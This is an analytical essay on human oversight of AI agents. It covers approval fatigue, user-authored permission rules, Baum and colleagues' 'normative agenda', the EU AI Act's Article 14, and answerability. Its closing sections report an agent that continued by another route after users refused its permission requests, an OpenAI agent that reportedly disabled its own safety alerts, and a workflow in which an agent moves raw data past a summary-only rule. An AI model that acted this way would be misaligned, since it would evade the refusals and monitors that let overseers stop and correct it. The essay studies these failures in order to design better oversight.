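Many agents ask the user for permission before they act. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a stream of such requests causes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention. It also argues that long use of agents weakens the skills a reviewer needs, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper that relies on other people's studies. In one, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. The paper also warns of a feedback loop, though it has no measurements of it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success, and agents may learn to write plans that are easy to skim.

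Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high rate proves little, because most requests probably concern harmless commands. An experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

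Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most requests with the automated check. The testers also had less to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if reviewers caught three times as many, they would still be doing badly.

Even an attentive reviewer who sees one action at a time cannot detect some violations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

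In their study, 80 volunteers judged requests of this and simpler kinds. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt, 32.5% when they could also see the original restriction and a full log, and 24.2% when the screen combined the relevant steps into one statement of the consequence. The drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the combined statement, and the extra time is a serious burden for someone with 320 requests a day.

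People seem more willing to object before the work starts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many of those rejections may be unrelated to safety.

### Rules, a week's work and a revision

Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. She first writes a *normative agenda*, a documented statement of the conditions under which the agent works for her. It has four kinds of content, and the group leader's first version might look like this:

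| Part of the agenda | What she might write |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Answer routine mail within a day and keep my mornings free |
| Limits on authority | You may decline meetings, but you may not agree to travel |
| Considerations | My university expects us to keep unpublished work confidential |
| Escalation triggers | Ask me if you don't know the sender or if money is involved |

The agent works within the agenda. Afterwards she reads its records, looking for patterns across many actions, and finds that it has been turning students away. She had never written down that supervision comes first, perhaps because no human colleague would have needed to be told. She adds a rule that the agent must offer students another time and ask her before declining the same student twice. She also tells it to hold all manuscripts until she has agreed. The agent then works within the revised agenda, and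 she reviews its records again.

The agenda can't be a complete list of instructions, because reasons have exceptions that nobody thinks of in advance. A rule to decline unsolicited media requests goes wrong if the journalist is also an old collaborator. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agent to treat many entries as reasons that other reasons can outweigh. This is sensible, but it makes the agenda harder to enforce. Software can block every email with a certain attachment, but it's much less clear how software could check whether the agent has given supervision due weight.

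*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the seven. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and blocked about 40%.

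This result is weaker evidence against advance rules than it appears, because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 did so because the participant approved them when asked. When a rule decided the outcome, it stopped 31 of 46 actions. The categories were also too broad. An airport ride that the task required and an unnecessary lounge pass both counted as spending, so neither "allow" nor "never" would have been right for both. Participants could not revise their rules after seeing what happened, so the experiment tested only the first step of the cycle.

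Claude Code's users tend to make the opposite mistake of allowing too much. Anthropic found that nearly half of command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and many of these permissions let the agent run almost any command.

### What separates an agenda from ordinary design

Every designer limits what a system will do later, so we need a way to tell oversight from design. Baum and Laux say that correction made in advance must have three features to count as oversight: it concerns a process that is already live from the provider's point of view, it fits one particular setting rather than the system in general, and the person making it can inspect the results and revise the limits. They consider the last feature the most important.

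The group leader's rule about students has all three features. But her power to revise the rule gives her only a corrective role. To count as an overseer, she must also meet their definition, and she hardly does if she never opens the agent's records.

Some engineers use the label "human over the loop" for people who control a system's goals and constraints. Baum and Laux instead treat setting limits in advance as one way of being *on* the loop. "Over the loop" makes clear that nobody watches each action, but it also fits a manager who sets the goals once and leaves, so it doesn't distinguish oversight from design.

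*Keeping an Eye on AI* also mentions "anticipatory oversight" through guardrails for highly autonomous systems, but as a topic for future research. Baum, Langer and Laux helped write both papers, so this mention is not independent support for the idea.

### How well the theory fits Article 14

The secretary agent would probably not be a high-risk system, so Article 14 of the AI Act wouldn't apply to it. That would probably change if the group leader let it turn down applicants for a job in her group, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

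Baum and colleagues argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14. They set three requirements for the agent's software and match them with four of the five points in Article 14(4):

| The software must let the overseer | Matching point | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Read the agent's actions against the agenda | (a), understanding and monitoring | Good, since unexpected behaviour may only show across many actions |
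| Write the agenda as reasons, with exceptions and conflicts | (c), interpreting the output | Indirect, since it gives her a standard for judging an action but doesn't explain the action |
| Change the agenda quickly and reliably, with alarms and stops outside the agent | (d) and (e), overriding and stopping | Good only because of the alarms and stops |

They don't match anything to point (b), on automation bias. This is a gap, because someone who reads an agent's tidy explanations of its own choices every Friday could easily come to trust them too much.

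The first obstacle to counting advance rules as oversight is the wording of Article 14(1), which is about overseeing a system while it is in use. That excludes rules that someone writes before launch and never revisits, but not the whole cycle, because the Friday reviews take place during the months when the agent is in use.

Point (d) is harder to satisfy because the overseer must be able to override or reverse an output "in any particular situation". A new rule about students changes next week's refusals but not the one the agent is sending now. Baum and colleagues reply that advance rules are meant to complement real-time intervention. The escalation triggers specify when the agent must hand a case to a person, and other mechanisms can halt the agent.

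This reply works, since point (d) doesn't oblige anyone to look at every action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a reviewer would meet the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. But the reply also implies that rules alone are not enough. Triggers cover only the situations that the group leader thought of, so she must be able to step in when no trigger has gone off.

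*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14(4) naively assumes that overseers can follow what an agent is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. This criticism is a problem for any theory that relies on people stepping in, including the reactive half of Baum and colleagues' proposal. It is also a good argument for setting some limits in advance, because an action such as sending a manuscript can't be reversed and can only be usefully controlled before it happens.

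Baum and colleagues think that if advance rules are necessary for effective oversight of a high-risk agent, and the available software can't meet the three requirements, deployers should wait. They think the record of agents in use suggests that the software doesn't yet meet them. They leave it to individual cases whether going ahead anyway would breach Article 14.

### Who has to answer for the agent

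Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer would be mainly responsible for writing the agenda. Under Article 14, the provider would have to build an agent that people can direct, inspect and correct, and might also supply a default agenda. It is unclear whether a deployer's agenda could modify a system so substantially that the deployer would become its provider under Article 25 and take on all the provider's duties.

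Moral responsibility is a separate question. Suppose the group leader's rules were sound and she read the records every week, but a collaborator's confidential draft leaked in a way nobody could have foreseen. She didn't control the leak or know about it, so many philosophers would say she isn't responsible, and perhaps that nobody is.

Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the collaborator an account of what happened and why she set up the agent as she did. They call this *strict moral answerability*, using "strict" in the legal sense, because it doesn't depend on fault. She owes the account to particular people, such as the collaborator or a student who lost her supervision, and they are entitled to ask for it even if no one can reconstruct the technical cause.

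Having to answer for a decision is different from deserving blame for it. The group leader may be able to show that her rules were right, or admit that they had a gap and explain why she couldn't have known about it. In either case she doesn't deserve blame. She can't use either defence if she never read the records.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to answerability of this kind because he thinks people can answer only for harm they had an opportunity to avoid in the situation. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. Their reply is convincing for someone who chose to delegate her mail and set the terms herself, but less so for an employee whose employer chose the agent and dictated half the agenda, and who might end up apologising for rules she disagreed with.

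If the agent ignores a sound rule, the provider has to answer for it. Baum and colleagues add that provider and user can both owe a full account of the same harm, since one person's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. In principle this keeps the user from becoming the scapegoat for a faulty product, but in practice a student can reach the group leader more easily than the software company. An account also doesn't compensate anyone, and Baum and colleagues don't address legal liability. They also don't cover cases in which several people share the oversight or several agents negotiate with one another.

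### Paperwork that looks like control

A company could have a long agenda, scheduled reviews and a neat revision history even if nobody reads the agent's records. Baum and colleagues respond to this objection with three safeguards. A real agenda gives reasons rather than just a checklist, a real inspection compares those reasons with what the agent did, and the person remains answerable whether or not she completed the formalities. They say these safeguards make an illusion of control easier to identify but can't prevent it.

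The first two safeguards help because an outsider can compare the revisions with the records and see whether the refused students' cases ever led to a new rule. The third doesn't help anyone detect the problem, because the group leader has to account for the work whether she did it or only pretended to.

Their theory suggests a better test because it requires the agent's behaviour to change when the agenda changes. An auditor could alter one rule in a test copy and see whether the agent acts differently. The auditor could also plant errors, as in the audit of the two banks, to check whether the group leader reads the records.

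### Agents that don't follow the rules

Even good rules are of little use if they don't control the agent. Some fail when they are applied to specific tools. Yan tested a language model that sorts software tools into plain-language categories so that a user's rules can apply to them. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the model let through 14% of the tools that belonged to a forbidden category.

An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, then watched the agent continue by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

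Baum and colleagues reply that an agenda shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation alone. Other software can restrict which tools the agent can use, raise an alarm or bring in a person. Hossain and colleagues' monitor works this way, keeping its own record of where each file came from so that it can apply a rule such as "summary totals only" without relying on the agent's description. In simulated tasks, using the monitor to block actions cut one agent's share of attempts ending in a violation from 43.3% to 5%. The reply therefore works well for rules that software can check, but less well for the group leader's wish that her students come first, which depends much more on the agent's own judgement.

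Hossain and colleagues also assume that nobody can tamper with the monitor. That assumption can fail. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an OpenAI agent with instructions not to send workplace chat messages switched off security alerts on 3 October 2026 while fixing a testing system. If an agent can do that, it can also disable the alarm meant to alert its overseer, who can't use her power to stop the agent if she doesn't know she should.

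*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that training can produce agents that evade oversight even when their instructions clearly forbid it, so adding "never switch off the alerts" to the group leader's agenda might not be enough. She would be safer if the alerts, the records and the stop button ran on a system that the agent has no permission to change.
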